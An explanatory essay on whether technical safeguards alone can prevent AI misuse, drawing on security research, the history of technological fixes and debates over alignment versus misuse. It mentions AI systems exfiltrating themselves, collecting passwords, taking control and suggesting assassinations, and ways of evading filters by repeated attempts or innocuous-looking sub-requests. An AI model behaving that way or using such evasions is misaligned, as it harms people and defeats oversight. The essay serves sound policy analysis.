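# Can technical fixes alone prevent the misuse of AI?

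## What misuse is, and the argument that technical fixes cannot prevent it

A person or group misuses artificial intelligence (AI) when they use it to cause harm that they intend or knowingly accept. Examples include committing fraud with a cloned voice and breaking into a company's computers with an AI system's help. Developers try to prevent misuse mainly through technical measures. They train their systems to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Critics argue that these measures can never be enough on their own, because whether a use is harmful depends largely on the user and the circumstances rather than on the system.

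In computer security, for example, a program's owner and an attacker need the same information, because most large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and some of those flaws would let a stranger take control of the machine. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill at finding such flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their tests of the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model then read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and reported any it found, with a demonstration that the flaw was real.

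Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used an early version of Mythos Preview to check its own code for flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found in that first evaluation. Anthropic's researchers also tested the opposite use, measuring how often a model could write code to exploit Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also used Mythos Preview to obtain working exploits for other software.

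Criminals also appear to have used AI to find software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group that had code to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system-administration tool and planned to use it on a mass scale. Google's analysts had high confidence, based on the code's structure and content, that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. They alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

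Carlini and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview became skilled at attacking software through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, although Anthropic had not specifically trained it to do so. The same improvements also made it better at repairing software flaws. This is an example of dual use, in which the same knowledge or capability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

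### Misuse and three other kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. The definition of misuse above is slightly wider because it also covers harm that the user knowingly accepts. For example, someone who sells a fake investment scheme may want only the money, but knows that the buyers will lose their savings.

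*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for AI systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its definition of misuse requires that the user act against the developer's intent. That condition suits a company planning its own defences, but it excludes developers who build or run a system in order to do harm, which this report also counts as misuse.

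Misuse differs from other AI harms in that the user intends harm. For example, someone who wants to extort a hospital might have an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, look for flaws in the hospital's network. The same search can also cause harm when the hospital itself requests it. The agent might shut down a patient database because nothing in its information shows that the database is in use. That is an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake, because the system causes harm by error and nobody intended it. If the agent instead starts collecting staff passwords for an end that neither the hospital nor the developer set, that is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals nobody gave it. Harm can also follow when everyone behaves reasonably. If thousands of organisations run such searches in the same month, the volunteers who maintain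 a shared piece of software might receive too many reports to handle and miss the urgent one. Shah and colleagues class such harms as structural risks, which no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system would have averted.

In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford University course, Stamos sorts AI safety problems in nearly the same way, by the source of harm. The source may be a system with goals of its own, a system that makes mistakes, a person who uses the system as a tool, or the spread of AI through society. The source affects which remedies work. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing before release, works well against accidents because nobody is trying to defeat it, but a person intent on misuse looks for whatever the tests missed.

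Real cases can mix these kinds. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. Other cases look like misuse but are not. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives users a reason to try again with more persuasive wording. Someone who talks a chatbot out of a mistaken refusal has bypassed a safeguard but has not misused the system, because they intended no harm.

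### Models, systems and safeguards

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of a current model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on a very large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs come closer to what they want. Early training teaches a language model to predict the next word. A later and much smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular use, such as conversation.

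A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, filters, and tools that let the models read files or run other programs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system.

A safeguard is a measure that developers place in or around a model to stop harmful use. Developers build trained refusals into the model's weights by fine-tuning it to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. With account monitoring, the company looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's requests and can cut that customer off.

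Which of these safeguards a user faces depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and every request passes through whatever filters and monitoring the provider has set up. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. A person who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the filters. The refusals are built into the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove them, and Rescorla notes that "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models are already easy to get. The developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

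### Reliability, intent alignment and refusal

People call an AI system "safe" based on several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Reliability is how consistently a system does the task its user sets, whatever the task is for. A system for finding software flaws that misses half of them is as poor a tool for a criminal as it is for Mozilla. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still be unreliable, as when it tries to find a flaw and fails. People who worry about misalignment are concerned with systems that are highly capable but lack intent alignment.

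Refusal of harmful requests is a third property. It conflicts with intent alignment whenever the operator makes the request, because the system is declining to do what the operator wants. Engineers often use "alignment" for the training that produces refusals, as Rescorla does, which obscures the conflict because the same word then covers both helping the operator and refusing to. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model is better aligned than the last one without having settled whether it would help a burglar.

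### The argument in four premises

The argument that technical fixes cannot prevent misuse runs as follows.

1. A reliable system serves whatever purpose its user gives it.
2. Some people have harmful purposes.
3. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the system cannot see.
4. Safeguards bind only the people who use systems that carry them.

Therefore, technical properties of AI systems cannot by themselves prevent misuse.

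Premises 1 and 2 together mean that some people will get competent help with doing harm from AI systems that are working perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that in misuse the user supplies the harmful objective and the system may follow it faithfully, so correct instruction-following cannot prevent the harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future systems with general intelligence would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if they were aligned, although they think alignment methods that don't add to that risk are possible in principle.

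Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that developers could build systems that refuse harmful purposes. In the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone is using it. An ill-intentioned user can hide those details from the model. For example, because Firefox's source code is public, a Mozilla engineer and an intruder can make identical requests to search it for flaws. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard research centre with which Narayanan is affiliated, introduced the essay with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model nobody can misuse is about as feasible as a computer nobody can use for bad things.

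Premise 4 applies even if premise 3 is false. A system that judged every request correctly would still restrain only its own users, and anyone it refused could go to an open-weight model with the refusals removed. Rescorla considers this decisive. He thinks safeguards can at most push a well-funded attacker onto open-weight models, where the attacker has to supply the computers and accept results slightly behind the best available. He concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical and that attention has to go to the downstream effects of misuse.

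The first of the four premises is close to being true by the definition of reliability, and the second hardly needs defending. Whether the third is true depends on how much a system or its provider can find out about a user. The fourth depends on which models are in circulation and how capable they are, which changes from month to month.

### What "prevent" and "alone" mean

Preventing misuse can mean stopping every case of it (strict prevention) or keeping the harm tolerably low (practical prevention). Nobody expects AI developers to meet the strict standard, since a single harmful case would violate it. Bengio and colleagues expect that risk management measures will fail to prevent some incidents, just as locks and criminal law fail to stop some burglaries.

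Developers generally aim for practical prevention. Shah and colleagues want each set of measures against misuse to come with a detailed argument that it reduces risk to "adequate levels". This is called a safety case, an engineering term for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Someone still has to decide how much harm is too much, and the answer depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A country can tolerate a fair number of AI-written scam emails, but it might not recover from a single engineered epidemic. For harms that severe, practical prevention means nearly the same thing as strict prevention.

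The argument has to show different things depending on which sense is chosen. The four premises imply that some misuse will get through. They don't establish how much will get through or how bad it will be, which are questions of fact.

A technical fix is a change to a technology that aims to solve a problem without changing what people want or how institutions treat them. Saying that technical fixes alone are not enough means that they must be combined with something of another kind, such as law, policing or checks on who the customer is. It does not mean that they are useless. Shah and colleagues, whose paper is almost entirely about technical measures, call such work "only half of the picture" and ask for effective governance to complement it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes technical safeguards as one part of risk management. It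 also finds that layering imperfect measures can give much stronger protection, since another layer may hold where one fails. Using several technical safeguards together still counts as relying on technical fixes alone.

The line between technical and non-technical measures is not sharp. For example, one measure Shah and colleagues list is restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Software can enforce this restriction, but the vetting is an institution's judgement about a person. Anyone who counts vetted access as a technical fix will find it harder to accept the conclusion that technical fixes cannot prevent misuse.

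Some technical measures are not properties of AI systems, so the conclusion about such properties does not apply to them. Mozilla, for example, made Firefox harder to attack with any AI model, open-weight or closed, by repairing 271 flaws. It did not have to alter a model or know who the attackers were. According to a second argument, which builds on this difference, people will misuse AI systems whatever safeguards developers put into them, so developers should build aligned systems, and defenders should use those systems to prevent, detect and repair the harm.

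## Technological fixes for social problems, and when they succeed

People argued about whether technology can solve problems of human behaviour long before they argued about AI. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the term "technological fix" to 1965 and to Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The idea is older. In the 1920s Howard Scott, who led a movement to apply engineering to the whole of society, told a story about streetcars that appears in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018). In the story, passengers kept falling off crowded running boards and hurting themselves, despite laws, policing and public education. Engineers solved the problem by building streetcars with no outside platform to stand on.

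### Weinberg's argument

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) holds that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. What he calls social engineering tries to change their behaviour through laws, moral teaching, education and organisation. He thought this slow and frustrating, because it asks large numbers of people to give up something they want now for a later, shared benefit. Instead of trying to change behaviour, a technological fix either removes the problem while people's attitudes stay the same, or changes the problem enough to make it easier to solve.

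One of Weinberg's examples is drunk driving. If people insist on driving drunk, manufacturers can build cars that prevent injuries even in a severe crash. He credits the safety campaigner Ralph Nader with observing that safer cars would cut deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. Another example is the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that stays in the womb. It requires a single decision, whereas the contraceptive pill works only if a woman is motivated to take it every day. Weinberg also thought the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a technological fix for war, because it had given leaders a strong reason to fear for their own survival, even though it had not made anyone more tolerant.

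These fixes depend on people's decisions to different degrees. A safer car protects even a drunk driver who has given no thought to safety. An IUD requires one decision. The hydrogen bomb prevents war only as long as every leader who could start a war prefers not to. The bomb is also the only one of these fixes that has to restrain people who may want to do harm, and Weinberg admitted that the peace it produced was "terribly fragile".

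Weinberg also conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He agreed with his critics that fixes are temporary expedients that do not reach the heart of a problem, and that putting a fix into effect takes social action. "Technology will never replace social engineering," he concluded. But he still thought that fixes could make hard problems less hard and, above all, allow time for slower social change.

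He thought the nuclear peace was unstable partly because attackers had an advantage. To correct this imbalance, he proposed "passive defense", meaning civil defence, the protection of a population against attack. Civil defence reduces the damage an attack can do without changing the weapon or the attacker's wishes. People who propose using aligned AI systems for defence make a similar argument today.

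Some of Weinberg's critics tried to work out which problems suit a technological fix. Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, sociologists whose criticism Johnston quotes, accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sensible fixes because both fitted values that people already held. They thought Weinberg was wrong to treat poverty as similarly tractable. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner who had promoted technological solutions before Weinberg did, objected to Weinberg's plan for huge nuclear-powered complexes that would desalinate water and make fertiliser. Meier argued that similar schemes had failed because their planners neglected "people problems" such as law, customs, education and management.

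### Three rules for choosing problems

In 2008 the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for telling which problems a technological fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes the rules and the pair's main comparison, between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Researchers have long studied both, but vaccination has made far more progress.

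The first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, because nearly everything needed to prevent the disease is in the dose. Vaccines therefore work well even in the United States, whose health care system Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional". By contrast, whether knowledge about how to teach reading helps a child also depends on teachers' training, incentives and the organisation of schools, and problems with any of these can keep it from helping.

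One of Weinberg's own proposals fails this rule. In August 1965, two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended, he wrote to one of President Johnson's science advisers to suggest air-conditioning slum housing, on the grounds that riots seemed to break out in the hottest weather. Johnston also describes a second letter, in which Weinberg estimated that this would cost $40 million for about 150,000 dwellings. Even if heat made riots more likely, air conditioners would have done nothing about the racism and poverty that had angered the rioters.

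The second rule is that people must be able to judge a fix's effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of polio in the United States, where cases fell from almost 58,000 in a single year in the early 1950s to none in 2000. Results this clear help parents, doctors, insurers and regulators act together without agreeing on much else. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has produced comparable evidence of improvement, even over a century.

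The third rule is that research is most likely to help decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers have had one for more than two centuries. Reading researchers are still trying to explain how children learn or fail to learn. Sarewitz and Nelson think governments shouldn't promise quick social benefits from research at that stage.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the rules in their original form as a broad heuristic for assessing technologies. The rules are better for ranking candidate technologies than for giving a yes-or-no answer about one.

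### The rules applied to two AI filters

Suppose a company adds two filters to a chatbot. One blocks instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The other blocks phishing emails, which trick the reader into revealing a password or sending money.

The pathogen filter acts more directly on a cause of harm than the phishing filter does. Someone who wants to make a pathogen but lacks the training needs instructions, and the filter withholds them. This person also needs materials and laboratory skill, and might find the instructions elsewhere, but the blocked text is still part of the danger. The text of a phishing email, by contrast, may match that of an honest one, such as a bank's request to confirm a payment. It becomes harmful when a criminal sends it from a false address with a link to a fake website, steps the chatbot may never see. If the filter blocks the request, the criminal can still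 write the email unaided, as criminals did before chatbots existed.

The rule about uncontroversial criteria gives a more mixed result. Two biologists can probably agree on whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, although they may argue over borderline research questions. Developers can therefore test a pathogen filter on questions that specialists have marked as dangerous. A draft email may have no correct label, because a fraudster, a bank and a company that tests its own staff with fake phishing could all ask for the same text. The final outcomes of phishing are easier to assess, however, because banks and police can count fraud losses. Engineered epidemics are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that a pathogen filter works, so the filter will never have a record like the polio vaccine's.

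Both filters can build on existing methods for classifying text. The makers of the pathogen filter also have an agreed starting point for what to block, because governments already list the pathogens they restrict. For phishing, the most developed technical core is in email providers' spam filters. Providers have run these filters for decades, and the filters can use the sender's address, the links and the number of people who received the same message. Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule would favour research on spam filters over research on a filter around the chatbot.

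The pathogen filter does best overall, mainly because it withholds something that some attackers need and cannot easily make. It is still a weaker fix than a vaccine, which protects the recipient wherever the infection comes from, because the filter acts on only one of the places where an attacker might get help.

### Opponents who adapt

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules don't cover people who want the fix to fail. Even a drunk driver doesn't try to defeat the airbag, so laboratory crash tests are a fair guide to next year's accidents. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but not deliberately. A malicious user, by contrast, can read about a filter, try it out, and change the request until something gets through. Tests that use last year's harmful requests will therefore tend to overstate how well the filter works.

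Even a filter that rarely fails can be beaten by repeated attempts. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a thousand, at random. Someone who makes *n* independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a thousand attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer, and can then reuse the successful wording or share it. A provider can reduce *n* by closing accounts that keep making suspicious requests, which is one reason monitoring helps even when a filter is in place.

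Even when a technology's failure rate is low, the total risk rises as its use grows, unless the technology keeps improving. In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) used an estimate that a certain type of nuclear reactor had a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down in a given year. With 100 reactors, that means an expected 0.005 meltdowns a year, which he found acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, it means one every two years, which he thought was probably too many. He applied the same reasoning to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

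Weinberg did consider fixes aimed at wrongdoers. In a 1967 paper that Johnston quotes, he recommended electronic burglar alarms because they would considerably increase the risk to prowlers, even though they did nothing about the causes of crime. This is a reasonable case for alarms, but a burglar can choose a house without one, just as a user refused by one company's chatbot can turn to an open-weight model. The same year, Weinberg suggested to the US Department of Defense that it build a wall between North and South Vietnam to keep out northern forces. He soon backed away from the idea, calling it "very amateurish". Johnston notes that opponents of the Vietnam War were already pointing out that advanced military technology was failing against the guerrilla methods of a resourceful enemy.

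Technical fixes can still work against opponents who adapt, depending on their resources. By the late 1970s engineers were looking for ways to stop people from diverting reactor fuel into bombs. One idea was to "denature" the fuel by mixing it with an isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction, or with a highly radioactive contaminant. Weinberg thought such technical approaches were quite likely to succeed against groups smaller than a state. He considered them important but "not sufficient" against states, and called for new political and institutional mechanisms as well. A plausible reason is that a state can build a plant to purify the fuel, which a small group would find very hard. Rescorla similarly concludes that AI safeguards cannot stop well-funded attackers.

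A fix can still work against an opponent who adapts if getting round it takes more resources than the attacker has, or a skill the attacker lacks. The pathogen filter has some chance of stopping an untrained person working alone, provided that person cannot get access to an unfiltered system of similar ability. The phishing filter has a much smaller chance of stopping an attacker, because writing an email takes little effort.

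### Whether technology is neutral

According to a common view, technology is neutral and only people do good or harm with it, so looking for the solution in the technology is a mistake from the start. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates this view with the US National Rifle Association's slogan against gun control, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." On this view, all that matters about a gun is who uses it and for what purpose.

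The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a version of this view in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. If objects contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the objects, but they cannot. Therefore objects either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

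Pitt directs much of this argument at Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner argues that technical things can have political qualities. His best-known example is the low overpasses above the parkways on Long Island, New York. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Pitt replies that a drawing of an overpass shows only a number for its height, and asks where in the drawing the racism is.

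Historians dispute Winner's account of the overpasses, but Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that even a merely possible counterexample would refute the strong neutrality thesis, which holds that no technological object could ever embody a moral value. He also argues that Pitt's way of looking for values leaves out too much. A purely physical description of an overpass or a hammer omits its function, which people can discover by investigating how the object came about and what it does. Heyndels thinks an object's values can come from its intended function or from unintended harmful functions.

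Miller offers a test for finding such values. An object embodies a value if it performs a function that reflects the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. City benches with high bars between the seats are a good candidate, since the bars keep homeless people from lying down. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack software would probably not embody a harmful value, because the coding and reasoning skills behind it have an obvious legitimate justification. A filter that blocks pathogen instructions would embody the value of safety, since that is its only purpose.

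Pitt's thesis leaves open how much good a design change can do. Someone can deny that a gun contains values and still accept that an angry person is more likely to kill if they have one. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* compares guns with pillows. People have smothered relatives and spouses with pillows, but guns are "much more biased toward killing people". IEET, an institute for technology ethics, has discussed the philosopher David Morrow's explanation of this sort of bias, which is that a technology makes some options easier than they were, so people choose them more often.

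The slogan about guns suggests a stronger and less plausible claim, that design makes no difference to how much harm people do. If that were true, developers would be wasting their time on safeguards, and governments should focus only on users, through licences, background checks and policing. If Winner and Morrow are right that designs favour some uses over others, developers can reduce misuse by making harmful uses harder, and they share responsibility when they make those uses easy. But a design can favour a use without determining it. A gun that fires only for its registered owner is less useful to a thief, but just as useful to an owner who wants to commit murder.

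Designers can prevent more misuse when the harmful use needs something that legitimate uses do not. Few of a chatbot's users need detailed instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can withhold them from the public with fairly little inconvenience to legitimate users, most of it to specialists. Phishing is harder to prevent this way because it relies on an ability that legitimate users also need. If a developer removed a chatbot's ability to write a convincing message from a bank, the bank could not use the chatbot to write to its customers either.

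## Why a system that obeys its user can still do harm

The first premise of the argument against technical fixes is that a reliable system serves whatever purpose its user gives it. Suppose an official in an interior ministry orders an AI agent to list people who have peacefully opposed the government. The agent collects names from petitions, matches them with protest photographs and phone records, and works out who organises the others. By morning the official has several thousand names and addresses. The people on the list may go to prison because the agent did what the official asked, without making mistakes or pursuing a goal of its own.

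The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this kind of danger follows from the usual meaning of alignment. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him, a completely aligned system "by definition, tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Friederich was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would surpass humans in virtually every cognitive ability. Its operators could use those abilities, and if they had a monopoly or near-monopoly on the system, they might have far more power than any present technology provides. Friederich's argument does not require the first operators to be malicious, because they could change their minds or lose their positions to others, and the system could then be used for the new purposes.

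Compiling the official's list takes a lot of clerical work and someone willing to do it, but not an AGI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aspiring dictator currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. A clerk who received the official's order might resign, leak it to a newspaper, or leave out a neighbour's name. The paper describes this "imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny. It raises the worry that governments will replace these workers with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the person in charge and obey the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble.

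### How better alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restate Friederich's argument using the idea of an alignment target, the group whose goals a system is built to serve. Any member of the group can use the system for their own benefit. The system gives no weight to the aims of people outside the group, so there is no limit to how badly it may frustrate those aims. In the example, the group consists of the official and the official's superiors, and the dissidents are outside it.

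The other half of their argument concerns systems that are not aligned with anyone. Such a system may itself be dangerous, but it is a poor tool because its operators cannot rely on it to carry out a plan with many steps. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys, apparently because it had learned to treat collecting them as the goal.

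A surveillance agent could go wrong in the same way. If its training rewarded it for every name it found, it might learn to list anyone, dissident or not, and fill the list with people who had once shared a newspaper article. The ministry would then struggle to find the organisers, though a sufficiently brutal one could arrest everyone on the list. A method that prevented this fault in a hospital's AI system would probably prevent it in the ministry's too.

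Yum applies this reasoning to language agents, which combine a large language model with text files that record the agent's goals, plans and observations in ordinary language. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed such agents to make alignment easier, since people can state a goal in plain words and read the agent's reasoning. Yum replies roughly as follows.

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
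2. They therefore make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to lead to harm.
3. They therefore make harmful AI systems more likely, and probably do humanity more harm than good.

The second step is hard to dispute, because harmful intentions are a subset of human intentions. The third contains two claims. Yum supports the first, that harmful systems become more likely, by noting that groups such as armed forces, criminal organisations and governments that want to control their own populations have strong motives to build them. His case for the second, that the harm probably outweighs the good, is weaker. He argues that some harms are irreversible, that malicious users skip the approval processes that slow down medical uses, and that causing harm is easier than sustaining a benefit. Yum admits that these arguments are speculative. They also leave out how much defenders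 might gain from systems that are easy to direct.

Yum considers the objection that misaligned AI is already dangerous enough, so deliberate misuse adds little. He answers that misaligned systems often make harmless errors, as when a program meant to write Christmas carols produced nonsense, whereas a system aligned with a destructive purpose is dangerous almost every time. His answer fairly describes the weak systems in his examples, but it is less reassuring about very capable ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a misaligned AGI might take control from humanity altogether.

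Another objection is that powerful malicious groups can already get AI systems to do what they want. Yum replies that easier alignment helps people who cannot program, and that even a powerful organisation gains from being able to read an agent's reasoning. An organisation that wanted to build a biological weapon might hold back for fear that its AI would make an error, then go ahead once it could check the agent's plans. The official would benefit too, because an agent that recorded why it included each name would be easier to correct.

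### Why the relation is a tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that developers face a strict dilemma in which aligned AGI always leads to catastrophic misuse and misaligned AGI always leads to a takeover. One of their reasons is that alignment comes in degrees. A partially aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power, yet too unreliable for a long malicious campaign. It might also pose both risks, if it is obedient enough to carry out a single catastrophic act but not enough to rule out a takeover. A partially aligned agent might be unable to track dissidents for years but still able to compile one list of them, which a government could use to arrest them in a single night.

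Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A system is statically aligned if its goals match its target's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the target's change. Suppose the ministry first wants the names of people planning bombings, and later, under a new minister, wants the names of critical journalists. A statically aligned agent would keep looking for bombers, while a dynamically aligned one would start looking for critical journalists.

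Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. Static alignment limits misuse only because the system stops doing what its operators want once their goals change, which makes a powerful system dangerous in a different way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which type current training produces. Training a model to follow whatever instruction it receives seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

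They also doubt that every misaligned system would be equally dangerous. A system that follows habits suited to particular situations, or whose goals are limited in time and scope, may have less reason to accumulate power than one that plans towards an unlimited goal. It is therefore possible in principle to lower one risk without raising the other. They claim that, other things being equal, more alignment reduces the risk of takeover and increases the expected risk of misuse. They call this an empirical tradeoff because the size of each effect depends on the technique and on who can use it. They judge that many current alignment techniques plausibly do make catastrophic misuse more likely, but they base this on how the techniques work and have no measurement of the increase.

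### Serving everyone's interests

One way to escape the tradeoff would be to widen the alignment target to include everyone with moral standing, which would leave nobody for the system to ignore. The system would have to consider the dissidents' interest in staying out of prison, and would presumably refuse the official's order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that widening the target this far defeats the purely conceptual version of Friederich's argument.

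But the members of such a large group want incompatible things. The official wants a list that the dissidents do not want to exist. Widening the target protects the dissidents only if the agent weighs everyone's goals together, instead of obeying whichever member of A gives the orders. Someone has to decide how to weigh those goals, including how much the agent should credit the government's claim that the protesters threaten public order, and whether a large majority's wish to silence a minority should count at all. In practice the system's designers would make these choices, and the official and the dissidents would have little say.

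There is also little commercial demand for such a system. Companies earn more from AI that does what its paying users want, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask who would want an assistant that deliberately resists requests. Some safety researchers want compliant systems for a different reason. They aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals. A developer that discovers it has given a corrigible agent the wrong goals can repair the mistake, but a ministry that takes over the agent can also replace its concern for everyone with concern for the ministry. An agent that firmly kept its original goals would be harder to misuse in this way, but if those goals were bad, it would also be harder to stop.

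### Training systems to be harmless

More commonly, developers let the system serve its user but train it to decline harmful requests. They usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a language model that applies a written list of principles.

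The three aims can conflict. In the official's case, helpfulness favours compiling the list, while harmlessness favours refusing. Honesty rules out some ways of protecting the dissidents, such as inventing names or pretending that the records contain nothing useful. The agent can be honest and harmless by refusing openly, but then it doesn't help the official. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that people often exploit such conflicts when they try to get round a model's training. The official might try this by asking for separate lookups that each resemble ordinary office work, and the agent might not recognise their purpose.

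The history of GPT-4 shows how much depends on the developer's decision to train a model to be harmless. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and later trained it to be more harmless. An outside tester with access to the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, and named them. OpenAI apparently never planned to release that version, which was arguably well aligned with its user and would therefore have helped a malicious user considerably.

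Guest and colleagues define alignment by what the developer intended. If a company forbids political surveillance and its agent refuses the official, the agent is aligned in this sense. More alignment then means less misuse by users, the opposite of what Friederich's argument would suggest, because the alignment target is now the company. They recognise that this leaves a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment makes matters worse because the party the system is aligned with wants to misuse it. If the ministry trained the agent itself, the ministry is the developer and decides what the agent treats as harmful.

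Some people object to developers making these decisions, even with good intentions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how a developer's definition of harmlessness can interfere with the loyalty an agent would owe its user under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, whose image generator in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a "white couple", although it would draw couples of other races. Google said it had not intended these results, but the episode led many people to worry that AI companies were building their employees' political values into their products.

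### Making systems obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following" AI agents, which would be loyal to their users but would refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. *AI Agents and the Law* takes a similar position, that an agent should be loyal except where its actions would break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, the law is a more legitimate constraint on AI systems than a company's values, because elected representatives make it. Courts can also settle disagreements about what the law means, and ethics has no equivalent.

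The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. An AI henchman, which serves only its user's interests, treats the law this way on the user's behalf. It will break a law whenever the expected benefit to the user exceeds the expected penalty. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an alternative, an "internal point of view" from which people accept rules as a guide to their own conduct. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that agents designed to act on this view would obey the law even without sanctions, and might respect its purpose as well as its wording.

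This matters most in government, where penalties after the fact are already weak. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under United States law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because it is not legally a person, and the state might be immune from suit. An agent that refused to break the law would have prevented the injury.

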